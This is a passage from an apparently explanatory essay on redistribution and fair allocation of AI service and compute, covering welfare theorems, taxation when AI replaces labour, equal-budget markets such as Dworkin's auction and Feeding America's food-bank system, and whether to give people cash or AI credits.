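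Smoothness matters, because a government can redistribute some wealth between two sharply different types. If scholars mostly want books and prodigals mostly want showy goods, the government can take some wealth from the scholars and give it to the prodigals. A scholar would still prefer the smaller bundle full of books to the larger bundle of showy goods. Esther and Frank also differ sharply, which is why the government could move 22.5 between them without loss. But Hammond points out that the scheme fails if people can trade on the side, because a scholar can then pose as a prodigal, collect the showy goods and swap them for books.

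In his lecture notes *The 2nd welfare theorem under asymmetric information*, Vassilakis gets a similar result with two people. Each produces one unit of consumption per unit of work and has a private number between 0 and 1 for how much they value consumption against effort. Efficiency requires a person with the number *a* to do *a* units of work, as long as both consume something. To give people a reason to report honestly, a report that raises someone's work must raise their consumption by the same amount. Each person therefore consumes what they produce plus a constant. The constants add up to zero, and if the rule treats both people alike, the constants are equal, so both are zero. If everyone knows one person's number, a fixed transfer between the two is possible, but its size can't depend on what the other person reports.

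Some visible traits predict earnings. In 2010 Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl calculated that, under standard tax theory, a tall American earning $50,000 should pay about $4,500 more tax than a short one with the same income, because tall people earn more on average. Almost nobody wants such a tax, and height is a poor guide to any one person's ability or need.

These results weaken one of the separation reply's arguments. If a central office knows too little about people to rank their requests, it also knows too little to set their budgets by ability and need.

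### The leaky bucket

In *Equality and Efficiency: The Big Tradeoff* (1975), the American economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. Some of the money is lost to administration, and more is lost because people change how they work, save and invest. Okun asked readers how much leakage they would accept before they opposed the transfer. His own limit was 60% for a tax on the richest 5% of families to help the poorest 20%.

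In *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (2020), Nathaniel Hendren used US tax records and earlier studies of how people respond to taxes to estimate how much money is lost in redistribution. He found that by making the income tax less progressive, the government could turn $1 of benefit to poor people into $1.50 to $2 for rich people. Conversely, giving the poor $1 costs the rich about $1.50 to $2, so between a third and a half is lost.

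In the auction for compute, pooling the money of Maria and the man with the dog video gave each of them $10,020. With Hendren's leak, each would get between about $6,700 and $8,000. Maria would still win easily, since a quarter of one per cent of the man's new budget is $20 or less. But Hendren's figures describe small changes to the present tax system. The loss from a tax rises roughly with the square of its rate, so a programme to equalise everyone's budgets would lose more.

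Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser compared 133 US policies and found that spending on the health and education of poor children gave the highest returns. Many of these programmes paid for themselves, because the children later earned more and paid more tax. Such programmes raise people's endowments instead of topping up their budgets, which takes about twenty years.

### If income stops coming from work

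Esther escapes the tax by working less, but that wouldn't help her if her income came from land or shares. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell therefore expects AI to make redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts. A society whose income comes from machines doesn't need to encourage hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work this out formally in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. Their main tool is a constant tax on everything people buy, which funds an equal grant to everyone. A 50% tax reduces what any wage or fortune can buy by a third, but it doesn't discourage saving. Someone who could double $1,000 in ten years can buy $667 worth of goods now or $1,333 worth later, so waiting still doubles what she can buy. A one-third tax on investment returns would leave her with $1,000 now or $1,667 later,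 which makes waiting less attractive.

As long as people work for a living, a tax on purchases discourages work, because it lowers what a wage will buy. This problem goes away in the limiting case where machines produce everything. The tax then falls only on wealth that people already had, so they can't avoid it by changing what they do. Korinek and Lockwood show that a high enough rate would bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as the government likes, with no loss of efficiency. The government could then nearly achieve the transfers that the second welfare theorem calls for.

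They add that Mirrlees's information problem may matter less with advanced AI. That is plausible for ability, because a government doesn't need to know what each person could earn if nobody earns wages, but it is much less plausible for need. In their model everyone has the same tastes, so once wages are gone people differ only in wealth, and equal consumption is the best outcome. Real people would still differ in health, in family duties, and in whether a landlord was suing them. Hammond's results still apply where the government can't observe those differences.

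The limiting case is also a long way off on current projections. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) discusses scenarios by Anthropic's economists. In the most extreme one, labour's share of US income falls from 60% to 45.2% by 2030, while GDP rises 32.4% above its level without AI. Total labour income is then almost the same as without AI, because 45.2% of the larger GDP is about 60% of the smaller one. Nearly half of all income would still come from work, and Esther could still cut her hours.

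Korinek and Lockwood show that a tax on labour can raise at most a share *s*/(1 + *e s*) of output, where *s* is labour's share of income and *e* again measures how strongly work responds to take-home pay. With *e* at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when labour earns 60% of income, 37% when it earns 45.2%, and under 10% when it earns a tenth. All US taxes together now raise about 25% of GDP. So labour taxes would still be useful even in the extreme scenario for 2030, though raising the full 37% would take a tax rate of 82%. In the longer run the shrinking tax base is a serious problem, because taxes on labour supply two thirds of US federal revenue, as Wenger notes in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026).

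The incentive problem can also return during the transition. In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), a tax on AI becomes optimal when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. This resembles Esther's choice, except that the abler worker changes occupation instead of hours.

### What each tax base runs into

People can evade a tax on purchases or do more for themselves at home, and both become more tempting as the rate rises. Korinek and Lockwood expect these responses to replace reduced work as the main limit on taxation. Trammell raises the risk that the rich could also postpone spending if they expect the rate to fall. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) adds that consumption taxes are generally regressive. That is a fair criticism of the tax alone, but if it is combined with an equal grant, the two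 together are progressive, because people who spend little get back more than they paid.

A tax on land or monopoly profit discourages nothing, because these are *rents*, meaning returns above what is needed to get somebody to do something. But Trammell estimates that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, so a tax on them can't raise more than that. That share may grow if machines eventually fill the earth, but it shows little sign of growing now.

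Monopoly profits from AI could be larger, and they are hard to identify. A company that earns a fortune from a model may be collecting a rent, or the reward for a risky investment that failed for most of its rivals. If the government taxes that reward, fewer companies will take the risk. The government would also have to separate AI profits from a company's other profits. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes making companies either report the profits they attribute to AI or put their AI business in a separate subsidiary, then taxing gains above a threshold. Either way, the company's own accountants would decide much of what counts as an AI profit.

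The same work considers a small tax on companies' use of AI, which would make them think harder before replacing workers. Korinek and Lockwood advise against raising revenue this way while people still account for most consumption. They would tax tokens that people buy for their own use and exempt those that businesses use in production, because taxing production leaves society with less to share. The disagreement arises partly because the first tax is meant to slow the displacement of workers and the second to pay for grants.

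That leaves capital itself, such as factories, chips and robots. Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive tax on it, partly because they care about who holds power as well as who gets to consume. They worry about capital flight. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital after around a decade. At 100%, this takes less than a year. They conclude that the tax needs global coordination and admit that this will be hard to get, since a tax haven full of robots might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

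Coordination would not solve the problem Albrecht raises in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), which is that people can avoid the tax without moving anything, by saving less. If savers insist on 4% a year after tax, a 50% tax on returns means that an investment must earn 8% before tax to attract money. Businesses drop the projects that earn less, workers have less equipment, and wages fall. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more investment shrinks. Albrecht's argument is strongest for the transition, while people still have wages to lose. It assumes that savers always require the same return, which may not be true of very rich owners who could hardly spend more if they tried. It doesn't apply to a constant tax on purchases, and Albrecht acknowledges that consumption and land could still be taxed.

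Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances especially heavily. They cite evidence that about half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend but didn't live long enough to use. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive.

Taxes on purchases also fail if the owners of AI companies, or the AI systems themselves, put nearly all the proceeds into more machines, because that leaves very little human consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital in this case to harvesting from a growing tree, where taking more now leaves a smaller tree later. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%, regardless of how productive the machines are.

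Weinzierl, in his *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), questions whether humans could still collect such a tax from AI systems they no longer controlled. If humans remain in charge, he is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood are. Governments already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits against the theory's recommendation, and he thinks they do it because such taxes make the system look legitimate. That benefit may outweigh the lost investment. He also doubts that large unconditional grants would be enough for people who had lost their careers. He would consider subsidising work instead, even though a work subsidy isn't lump-sum, because he cares about more than efficiency.

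### Sen's handbook

Even a government that knew exactly which transfers to make would have to get them through a legislature. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen wrote that the second theorem could be of real use only as part of some "revolutionary's handbook", as quoted in *Could homo œconomicus become a revolutionary?* (Arnsperger and De Villé, 2002). (The phrase also appears as "revolutionist's handbook".) Sen's point was that ownership of the means of production has to change before the market can produce the desired outcome. He observed that people who invoke the theorem to defend markets are often rather conservative and seldom ask for changes on that scale.

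Arnsperger and De Villé argue that the people in the standard model could never carry out the transfers. In their example, one person owns 5.5 units of one good and 3.5 of another, while a second person owns half a unit of each. Any deal that both accept must leave the rich one at least as well off as at the start, so no sequence of voluntary deals leads to an equal split. And since the people in the model judge only their own bundles, neither can judge an equal start to be fairer. Real voters do make such judgments, and many support taxes they will have to pay. Still, the example shows that redistribution leaves some people worse off, so it needs enough political power to overcome their opposition.

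AI could shift that balance either way. Trammell and Patel note that voters tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages, which should make it easier to tax. They also note that the rich may use their wealth to steer policy, and that a government with a robotic army would depend less on popular support.

Sen pointed out that the first welfare theorem still applies to a society that can't redistribute freely, but the second gives it no guarantee. For such a society he recommended mixed mechanisms that the second theorem doesn't cover, which for AI service might include adjusting prices as well as taxes. His point matters for anyone who relies on the separation reply before the transfers have happened.

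## Would equal budgets make the result fair?

The second welfare theorem leaves open which budgets are fair, and the simplest answer is that everyone should have the same. An *equal-budget market* is a competitive equilibrium in which everyone starts with the same purchasing power (economists call it competitive equilibrium from equal incomes). Its appeal is that the resulting allocation is *envy-free*, meaning that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. This test of fairness doesn't require measuring anyone's well-being.

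### Why equal budgets leave nobody envious

1. Everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so each person could have bought any bundle that somebody else bought.
2. Each person bought the bundle they liked best among those they could afford.
3. So nobody likes another person's bundle better than their own, and the allocation is envy-free.
4. By the first welfare theorem, the allocation is also efficient, as long as every good has a price, nobody's consumption affects anybody else, and everyone would always like a little more of something.

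A society could equalize budgets by giving everyone an equal share of every good and letting them trade, because equal shares have equal value at any prices. The economist Duncan Foley introduced the idea of an envy-free allocation in the 1960s. In 1974 Hal Varian proved that envy-free, efficient allocations exist whenever preferences are convex and people always want more.

When Ana and Ben each own half of everything, Ana ends up with 75 units of AI service and 33.3 of other goods, and Ben with 25 and 66.7. Both bundles cost 83.3, so either person could have bought the other's. Neither envies the other, since Ana finds Ben's bundle only as good as 68% of her own, and Ben finds hers only as good as 72% of his. Giving each person 50 units of each good would also avoid envy, but both would then gain by trading. When Ana owned only a tenth of everything, the market allocation was efficient,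 but she would have preferred Ben's bundle to her own.

Budgets don't have to be equal for the market to reach an efficient allocation without envy. In this economy, Ana can own anything from about 41% to about 58% of the wealth. But in a large population whose tastes vary gradually from Ana's to Ben's, budgets must be equal. Hammond's efficient rules can't give neighbouring types different transfers for the same reason, since a person who would gain by claiming to be someone else envies that other person's bundle.

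Without convexity, fairness and efficiency can conflict. Suppose two designers share four months of access to one AI tool and two months of access to another, and each gets value only from whichever tool they hold for longer. If they split both tools evenly, each has two useful months. If one instead takes all four months of the first tool and the other takes both months of the second, the first designer gains and the second loses nothing but envies the first. Because their tastes are identical, an envy-free allocation must give both the same number of useful months, and two each is the most they can have. So no allocation is both efficient and envy-free. Rajiv Vohra showed in 1992 that large fixed costs of production can cause the same conflict even when everyone's preferences are convex.

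### Dworkin's auction

In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made equal budgets the basis of a theory of justice. He drew heavily on Foley and Varian, according to an *Editors' Note* to one of Varian's later essays. Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors on an empty island, where nobody has a prior claim to anything. Each receives the same number of clamshells, which are useless except as money. An auctioneer puts everything on the island up for sale and adjusts the prices until every lot has one buyer and nobody wants to change their bids. The result should pass Dworkin's *envy test*, meaning that no survivor would rather have someone else's bundle.

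In this auction, other people's bids determine what each item costs, so a survivor who loves the one scarce wine gives up a lot of other things to drink it, and nobody owes them compensation. In an equal-budget market for compute, someone who insists on making long videos at the busiest hour would likewise have less left for everything else. Dworkin wanted people's shares to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", as *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) recounts. People may end up with more because they work harder, save more or prefer cheaper things, but not because they were born with more ability.

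Equal clamshells don't achieve the second half of that aim. Dworkin distinguished *option luck*, the result of risks people choose to take, from *brute luck*, the result of risks they didn't choose, such as being born blind. A blind survivor and a sighted one can leave the auction with equally good bundles, but a year later the sighted one will probably have more.

Dworkin's remedy is a hypothetical insurance market. He asks how much cover against blindness the average person would buy if nobody knew whether they were blind. The state then collects the premiums as taxes and pays the benefits to people who are blind. He treats low earning power in a similar way, which leads to something like an income tax.

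Dworkin rejected a more direct way of dealing with talent, which was to auction people's labour along with the land. Everyone would bid for a very productive farmer's time, and he would have to spend most of his clamshells to buy it back. If he then preferred to write poetry, he would have almost nothing else. Dworkin called this the "slavery of the talented". *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) argues instead that dropping the envy test at this point leaves an inequality between talented and untalented people that egalitarians can't justify.

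Pomona College's course notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022) raise two objections to the insurance scheme. Nobody actually chose the policy, so it is hard to see how it turns brute luck into chosen risk. The average policy might also pay too little to cover a disabled person's needs. According to the college's notes *Dworkin on equality*, even a generous payment may not eliminate envy, because someone who can't work also misses the social and psychological benefits of a job.

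### When the same budget does less

Amartya Sen goes further in his objection. Since his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, he has argued that resources matter for what people can do with them, and that people differ greatly in how well they can turn the same resources into health, mobility or a part in public life. Equal resources can therefore leave people very unequal in what they can do.

A user of AI service can be in this position without any disability. Suppose Grace and Hugo are both fighting a decision to stop their welfare benefits, and each has 100 units of AI service. Grace writes in English. Hugo writes in a language that the model breaks into twice as many tokens, so the same letter uses twice as many units. Grace can get 100 pages of help and Hugo can get 50. Hugo envies how far Grace's units go, but the two still pass an envy test that looks only at budgets and purchases, because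 he would be no better off with her 100 units than with his own.

If one user in ten is like Hugo, equal results would require about 91 units for each ordinary user and 182 for each user like him. Everyone would then get 91 pages.

Dworkin's insurance would probably give Hugo less than that. Suppose people value each 1% improvement in their results equally, however much they already have. One more unit of service takes Grace from 100 pages to 101 and Hugo from 50 to 50.5, which is 1% for both. A person who didn't know which of the two they would be would have no reason to move units from one to the other, so they would buy no insurance and Hugo would get nothing extra. More cautious people would buy some. Under one standard formula for caution, ordinary users would end up with 96 units and produce 96 pages, while users like Hugo would get 136 units and produce 68 pages. Only someone who cared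 solely about the worst case would insure fully. Someone who cared only about the average would want to move units from Hugo to Grace, because each unit produces more pages for her.

Defenders of the insurance scheme think its limits are a merit. If one user in ten needed a hundred times as much service, equal results would leave everybody with about 9 pages instead of 100. In Williams and Otsuka's *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Williams argues that hypothetical insurance may settle how much people owe to the unlucky without imposing unreasonable costs on the better off or relying too heavily on case-by-case intuition. This is an advantage over Sen's approach, which identifies the inequality but doesn't set a budget. But the scheme bases the amount owed on how ordinary people feel about risk, and it is not obvious why Hugo's claim should depend on that.

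Whichever standard a society prefers, it has to know who is like Hugo. A provider can see the language of a prompt, but if writing in Hugo's language doubled a user's budget, bilingual users would have a reason to write in it.

### The same currency for every agent

Tomašev and colleagues apply Dworkin's auction directly to AI. They expect people's AI agents to compete for shared resources, and they worry that some agents will be much more capable than others. They propose giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which the user's agent would bid for resources such as compute, data, specialised tools and priority in the queue. The agents themselves would not be auctioned. An agent would bid more for what its user wanted more, and large bids could require the user's approval. The designers would aim to satisfy a version of the envy test in which no user prefers another user's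 resources and unspent currency to their own.

Giving each person an equal budget also requires a reliable count of people. An attacker who creates a thousand fake users would collect a thousand budgets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest asking for proof that each account belongs to a unique human, for example by scanning people's irises or having other verified people vouch for them. Counting also gets difficult when agents work for companies or groups, and Tomašev and colleagues leave open how to share resources in that case.

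They admit two larger limits. An abler agent may bid more cleverly, and it may also get more out of whatever it wins. The second advantage is Hugo's problem again, with the quality of the agent taking the place of the language, and an equal starting currency does nothing about it. The other limit is that an auction serves only those who take part, so people who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other way to make their preferences count. (What happens when strong agents bargain with weak ones after a fair start is a further question.)

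### Food banks and business students

At least two organisations have run markets of this kind for years, using currencies that are worthless outside them.

Feeding America is a US nonprofit that distributes donated food to about 200 regional food banks. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, describes how it changed its method in 2005. Until then, food banks waited in a queue. When one reached the front, Feeding America offered it a truckload, which it had four to six hours to accept or refuse. Its place depended on how much food it had already received relative to its need, which was roughly the number of poor people in its area. The system achieved its aim of sending the same weight of food for every poor person. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' stock and didn't know what was in the rest. In KRPS's *How Feeding America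 uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025), Prendergast, an economist who helped design the replacement, recalled a food bank director who was sick of potatoes because he already had a warehouse full of them.

In the new Choice System, food banks bid for truckloads with a currency called shares. The rules are as follows:

- Each food bank's budget is proportional to its measured need. It can't exchange shares for dollars.
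- Twice a day, food banks submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. Every night the system hands the spent shares back out, again in proportion to need.
- Smaller food banks can borrow shares without interest or bid jointly for part of a truckload.
- Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking away food that nobody wants.

Feeding America learned from the prices that, between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Some food banks bought small amounts of expensive food and others bought large amounts of cheap food. Prendergast calls the first group food-rich and the second food-poor. He estimates that the food-poor group received 66% more of the cheaper food and 10% more of the expensive food than under the old system. It gained on both because the food-rich group left many of its shares unspent, which kept prices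 down. The labels need some care because he sorted food banks by what they bought, not by what was in their warehouses.

One of the designers, the director of a food bank in Michigan, had told Prendergast: "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He became one of the system's strongest supporters. A committee was available to hear complaints about fairness, but no food bank had ever made one. Food donations also grew by over 50 million pounds in the first year, from a base of 200 to 220 million. In a later paper, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast puts the rise at roughly 100 million pounds around the time of the change. Both figures compare donations before and after the change, so other causes may account for part of the increase.

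Altmann checked the gains with a different method in *Choice by Design*. He used bids from 165 food banks in 26,617 auctions between 2014 and 2017 to estimate what each food bank needed and when, then simulated what the old queue would have given them. The Choice System did as much good as 32.7% more food would have done, and on average it left 87.9% of food banks better off. About 36% of the gain came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, and another 48% came from offering many loads at once instead of one at a time.

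The system was still running in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025). The system is the best evidence that an organisation can set budgets first and then let bids decide who gets what. But the food banks' budgets are equal only per poor person, and Feeding America could set them that way because poverty figures are public and hard to fake. Prendergast also thinks the market works because over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that loses one auction can usually wait for the next. Computing capacity is also available every day, but Maria can't wait another day because she has to file her answer in the morning.

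The Wharton School, a business school in Pennsylvania, came closer to equal budgets. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes how the school allocated places in up to 350 courses to about 1,700 students each semester. Students had previously bid for courses with fake money, which meant guessing what others would bid, and many disliked it. Under the new system, students reported which courses they wanted. A computer gave them nearly equal budgets, searched for prices, and bought each student the best timetable their budget allowed. For the spring 2014 semester, seven servers ran for 48 hours and tried two million sets of prices.

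The budgets have to differ slightly because nobody can take half a course. Suppose two students with 100 tokens each want the last place in a class. Both can afford it at any price up to 100, and neither can at a higher price. If one of them has 101 tokens, only that student can afford it at a price of 101. Some envy will remain, but under the theory behind the system, if one student envies another's timetable, removing a single course from that timetable ends the envy. The final stage, which fills empty places, is not part of the theory and lets second-year students choose first.

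In the two semesters that Budish and colleagues studied, empty places in courses with a positive price wasted less than 0.2% of the total value. In surveys, students were much more satisfied with the new system than the old one and thought it fairer. Several business schools have since made the same change, according to *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024). One theoretical claim was too strong. *Further progress on course allocation*, by Budish, Gao, Othman, Rubinstein and Zhang (2023), reports that with realistic numbers of students, a student can sometimes gain by misreporting preferences, though such opportunities are hard to find and the flaw seems fixable.

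Course Match partly addresses the first limit that Tomašev and colleagues admit. If one program buys for everyone, nobody gains from having a cleverer bidder, although people still have to be able to say what they want. The school also had an easier question to answer, because its students were in similar positions and their housing didn't depend on which courses they got.

### What bids can't show

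With equal budgets, a bid shows how much a person wants one thing compared with the other things they want. Tokarski (2026) proves in *Targeting Without Transfers* that the bid can't show how great the person's need is.

Tokarski considers an organisation that gives out several goods without charging money and wants them to do as much good as possible. Only the recipients know what the goods are worth to them. In the first example there are two goods, and equal budgets let everyone choose between a fixed amount of one and a fixed amount of the other, say two hours of legal help or two hours of tutoring from an AI system. Someone who values an hour of legal help at 0.9 and an hour of tutoring at 0.3 will take the legal help, and so will someone who values them at 0.09 and 0.03. The first person gets ten times as much good from the same two hours, but only the ratio of three to one affects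 the choice. A more complex scheme wouldn't help, because two people with the same ratio rank every possible offer in the same order.

This makes the result of Maria's auction less reassuring. When she and the man with the dog video each had $10,020, she won because the lease mattered more to her than the other things she could buy. Suppose her neighbour needs a lease checked just as badly, but also needs medicine, a car repair and a dentist. He can't put several hundred dollars into the auction, so he may bid no more than someone with no serious problems.

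Repeating the auction reveals a little more. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, imagine drivers who bid for a fast lane with tokens they can't sell. At the end of each day the system shares out the tokens the winners spent. A driver who bids high today has less for tomorrow, so people save their tokens for days when they are in a hurry. If AI budgets carried over like this, Maria could use little service in ordinary months and a lot in the week of the eviction notice. But her bids would show only how urgent a day is compared with her other days, and her neighbour, who has no quiet days, couldn't save up at all.

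In Tokarski's second example, the problem can be avoided when people in greater need are less particular about what they get. In an invented version, an organisation has 100 hours of legal help and 100 hours of tutoring for 100 people. Half of them are in serious trouble and could use either kind. An hour of the kind they prefer is worth 1 to them, and an hour of the other is worth 0.9. The other half want only one kind, and an hour of it is worth 0.5 to them. In both halves, as many people prefer legal help as prefer tutoring. With equal budgets, everyone gets two hours of the kind they prefer. Alternatively, the organisation could let each person choose between 1.4 hours of one kind and 1.3 hours of each.

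| | Equal budgets | With the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Person in serious trouble | 2 hours of one kind, worth 2.0 | 1.3 hours of each kind, worth 2.47 |
| Person who wants only one kind | 2 hours of it, worth 1.0 | 1.4 hours of it, worth 0.7 |
| Total worth for all 100 people | 150 | 158.5 |

People in trouble take the bundle because they don't much mind the mix, and the others don't want it, so the organisation gives more to those who need more without asking anyone about their need. The result is inefficient, since two people with bundles could swap so that each had 2.6 hours of the kind they prefer. But the organisation has to prevent such swaps, or people who want only legal help will take the bundle too and trade away the tutoring.

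The bundle does harm if needier people tend to be pickier. Tokarski cites evidence that poorer households are less choosy about which affordable home they get, but a family that insists on a bilingual school may have a child who particularly needs one. Maria is also picky, because only legal help is any use to her tonight. When the neediest people are the pickiest, the equal-budget market is often the best scheme. Tokarski also proves that it is essentially the only efficient scheme in which nobody gains by misreporting, so any improvement on it must give up some efficiency.

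An organisation that can see which groups are needier could give them larger budgets, as Feeding America does. Tokarski finds that this generally falls short of the best possible scheme. Because all groups face the same prices, a larger budget increases the amount a group can buy of every good in the same proportion, and it is usually better to change the mix as well. For example, food banks in farming regions receive plenty of fresh produce from local growers but not much food that keeps. Feeding America might do better to reserve some tinned and dried food for them than to adjust only their budgets.

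Need-based budgets may still do much better than equal ones. But to improve on equal budgets, the organisation would have to know what each group lacks and whether its neediest members are flexible or picky.

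## Should people be given cash or AI credits?

Once a government has decided how much to redistribute, it can pay cash, which people can spend on anything, or issue *AI credits*, which they can spend only on AI service or computing capacity. The separation reply supports cash, because it leaves spending choices to recipients, and credits restrict part of that spending in advance. Most economists would also start with cash, because a large enough credit leads people to buy AI service or capacity they value at less than its cost.

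### When credits work like cash

Ines, an invented example, has $1,000 a month and always spends 5% of her money on AI service. Her government can give her a grant in cash or in AI credits.

| Grant | Ines's AI service | Her other goods | Cash grant she would find equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 in cash | $52 | $988 | $40 |
| $40 in credits | $52 | $988 | $40 |
| $200 in cash | $60 | $1,140 | $200 |
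| $200 in credits | $200 | $1,000 | $125 |

The two small grants have the same effect. Ines would spend $52 on AI service if she got the $40 in cash, so when she gets it in credits, she uses them all, adds $12 of her own, and has $988 left for everything else. Credits and cash are equivalent for her up to about $53. A $200 credit is far more than she would choose to spend on AI service. She uses all of it because she would otherwise waste it, but $125 in cash would have made her just as well off, so the other $75 of public money does her no good.

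Credits stop working like cash once they exceed what a person would spend on AI anyway. For most people that amount is close to zero, because so few consumers pay for AI service. Even a $10 credit pushes someone who would otherwise spend nothing on AI toward using it instead of buying other things.

The textbook account may also understate how much small credits change behaviour. In *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (2018), Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro followed the grocery shopping of about half a million US households. Most families on food stamps already spend more on food than their stamps are worth, so in theory stamps should affect their spending just as cash would. But an extra $100 in stamps raised food spending by $50 to $60, while an extra $100 in cash raised it by $10 at most. People seem to treat money differently when it is labelled for a purpose, and they might do the same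 with AI credits.

A defender of credits can argue that people who have never used a strong model don't know what it is worth to them. That is a good reason to give everyone a trial month, but a weak reason to keep giving credits to people who have tried the service and would rather have the money.

Sam Altman funded an experiment that provides some of the best evidence on what people do with cash. According to TechSpot, it gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. The researchers reported in 2024 that people on the larger payment spent about $310 a month more than people on the smaller one, mostly on food, rent and transport. Anyone who thinks AI service should follow spending has to accept these choices, even if poorer people buy very little AI service after a large transfer.

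### Tobin's exceptions

The economist James Tobin gave the classic argument for exceptions to giving cash in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970). He agreed with other economists that cash is usually the better way to help poor people. But he noticed that many people who tolerate unequal incomes still want certain scarce things, such as medical care and votes, to be distributed more equally than the ability to pay for them. He called this view *specific egalitarianism*.

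Tobin's answer depended largely on whether a society can produce more of the good. If farmers can grow more food, a rich family can eat more without leaving less for others, and a guaranteed minimum is enough. If the supply is fixed, one person can get more only if someone else gets less. Wartime governments gave everyone the same non-transferable ration for this reason, and democracies don't let citizens sell their votes.

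AI service fits both descriptions, depending on the time span. Companies can build more data centres over several years, but tonight's capacity is fixed. Suppose 10 rich and 90 poor users share 1,000 units of compute tonight, and each rich user spends $90 and each poor user $1. The price settles at 99 cents a unit, so a rich user gets about 91 units and a poor one about 1. Now suppose everyone receives a $10 credit. Each rich user spends it in place of their own money and still spends $90 in all, while each poor user now spends $10. Total spending rises from $990 to $1,800, and the price rises to $1.80. A rich user now gets 50 units and a poor one about 5.6.

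So the credits move capacity to the poor, while a cash grant would move little if recipients spent most of it on rent. But a poor user's $10 now buys what $5.50 would have bought before, and the other $4.50 goes to whoever owns the chips. A ration of 10 units each would avoid that, but it would also prevent every trade that both sides would welcome.

Some uses of AI service are more like votes than food, because what matters is how much one side has relative to the other. If Maria spends $20 on her eviction case and her landlord spends $2,000, an $85 credit cuts the ratio from 100 to 1 to about 19 to 1. The credit helps her a lot if a hundredth reading of the lease finds nothing that the fifth missed. If the hundredth reading does find something, a minimum for Maria is not enough, and Tobin's reasoning would support limiting the landlord's use as well.

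### Topping up

Tokarski's bundle of legal help and tutoring reached people in trouble because it appealed to them more than to others. Economists have used the same idea to defend benefits in kind since Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser's work in 1982. A benefit that appeals mostly to needy people can reach them without anyone having to prove need, which cash can't do because everyone wants it.

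Whether this works depends on whether people can *top up*, meaning use the benefit and then buy more of the same good with their own money. Suppose a government offers 20 free units of AI service a month. A tenant would otherwise buy 15, and a consultant would buy 100. If topping up is allowed, the consultant takes the 20 free units and buys 80 more, receiving as much of the subsidy as the tenant. If people must choose between the free units and the private market, the consultant prefers to pay for 100, and only the tenant takes the offer. US food stamps allow topping up. Public housing in effect does not, because residents can't buy extra space to add to a public flat.

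Kang and Watt (2026), in *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution*, work out when such a programme is worth running. In their model, people differ in how much of a good they want, and anyone can buy any amount at cost in a private market. A government can sell the good on other terms and make some of it free, but can't pay people cash through the programme. Each person has a weight, the value to society of giving them one more dollar. Public money also has a weight, which reflects what it would achieve elsewhere.

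- Without topping up, some programme improves on leaving the market alone exactly when the largest weight of any person exceeds the weight of public money.
- With topping up, a small subsidy aimed at one kind of user also reaches everybody who wants more than that user. The test is therefore an average. The government looks at everyone who wants at least a certain amount, chooses the amount that makes this group's average weight as high as possible, and compares that average with the weight of public money.

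These tests become a comparison with cash if the government's alternative is to pay the same people equal cash grants. A dollar shared equally is worth the average of its recipients' weights. If the recipients form three groups of equal size, that is the simple average of the three groups' weights.

| | Neediest people want least | Neediest people want most |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of light, medium and heavy users | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
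| Value of a dollar paid as equal cash grants | 2 | 2 |
| Highest weight (the test without topping up) | 3 | 3 |
| Highest average from some level of use upwards (the test with topping up) | 2 | 3 |

If the neediest people want the most of a service, as Kang and Watt expect for disability care, the programme beats cash whether or not people can top up. If the neediest want the least, as with housing, the programme beats cash only when the government can prevent topping up. When it can't, the people the programme reaches are at best as needy on average as the whole population, so it does no better than the equal grant.

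AI service looks like housing, since better-off people are more likely to pay for it. General credits that people can top up would then do less good than the same money in cash. Credits for a specific problem, such as fighting an eviction or appealing against a refused benefit, might do better, because people with those problems want more of that service. However, the model measures how much people want a service by how much they would pay for it. Maria would pay no more than $20 for help she badly needed, so she counts as a light user, and a programme for "heavy users" of legal AI could end up serving lawyers. Restricting the credit to a tenant's defence solves this, but someone has to check who is eligible.

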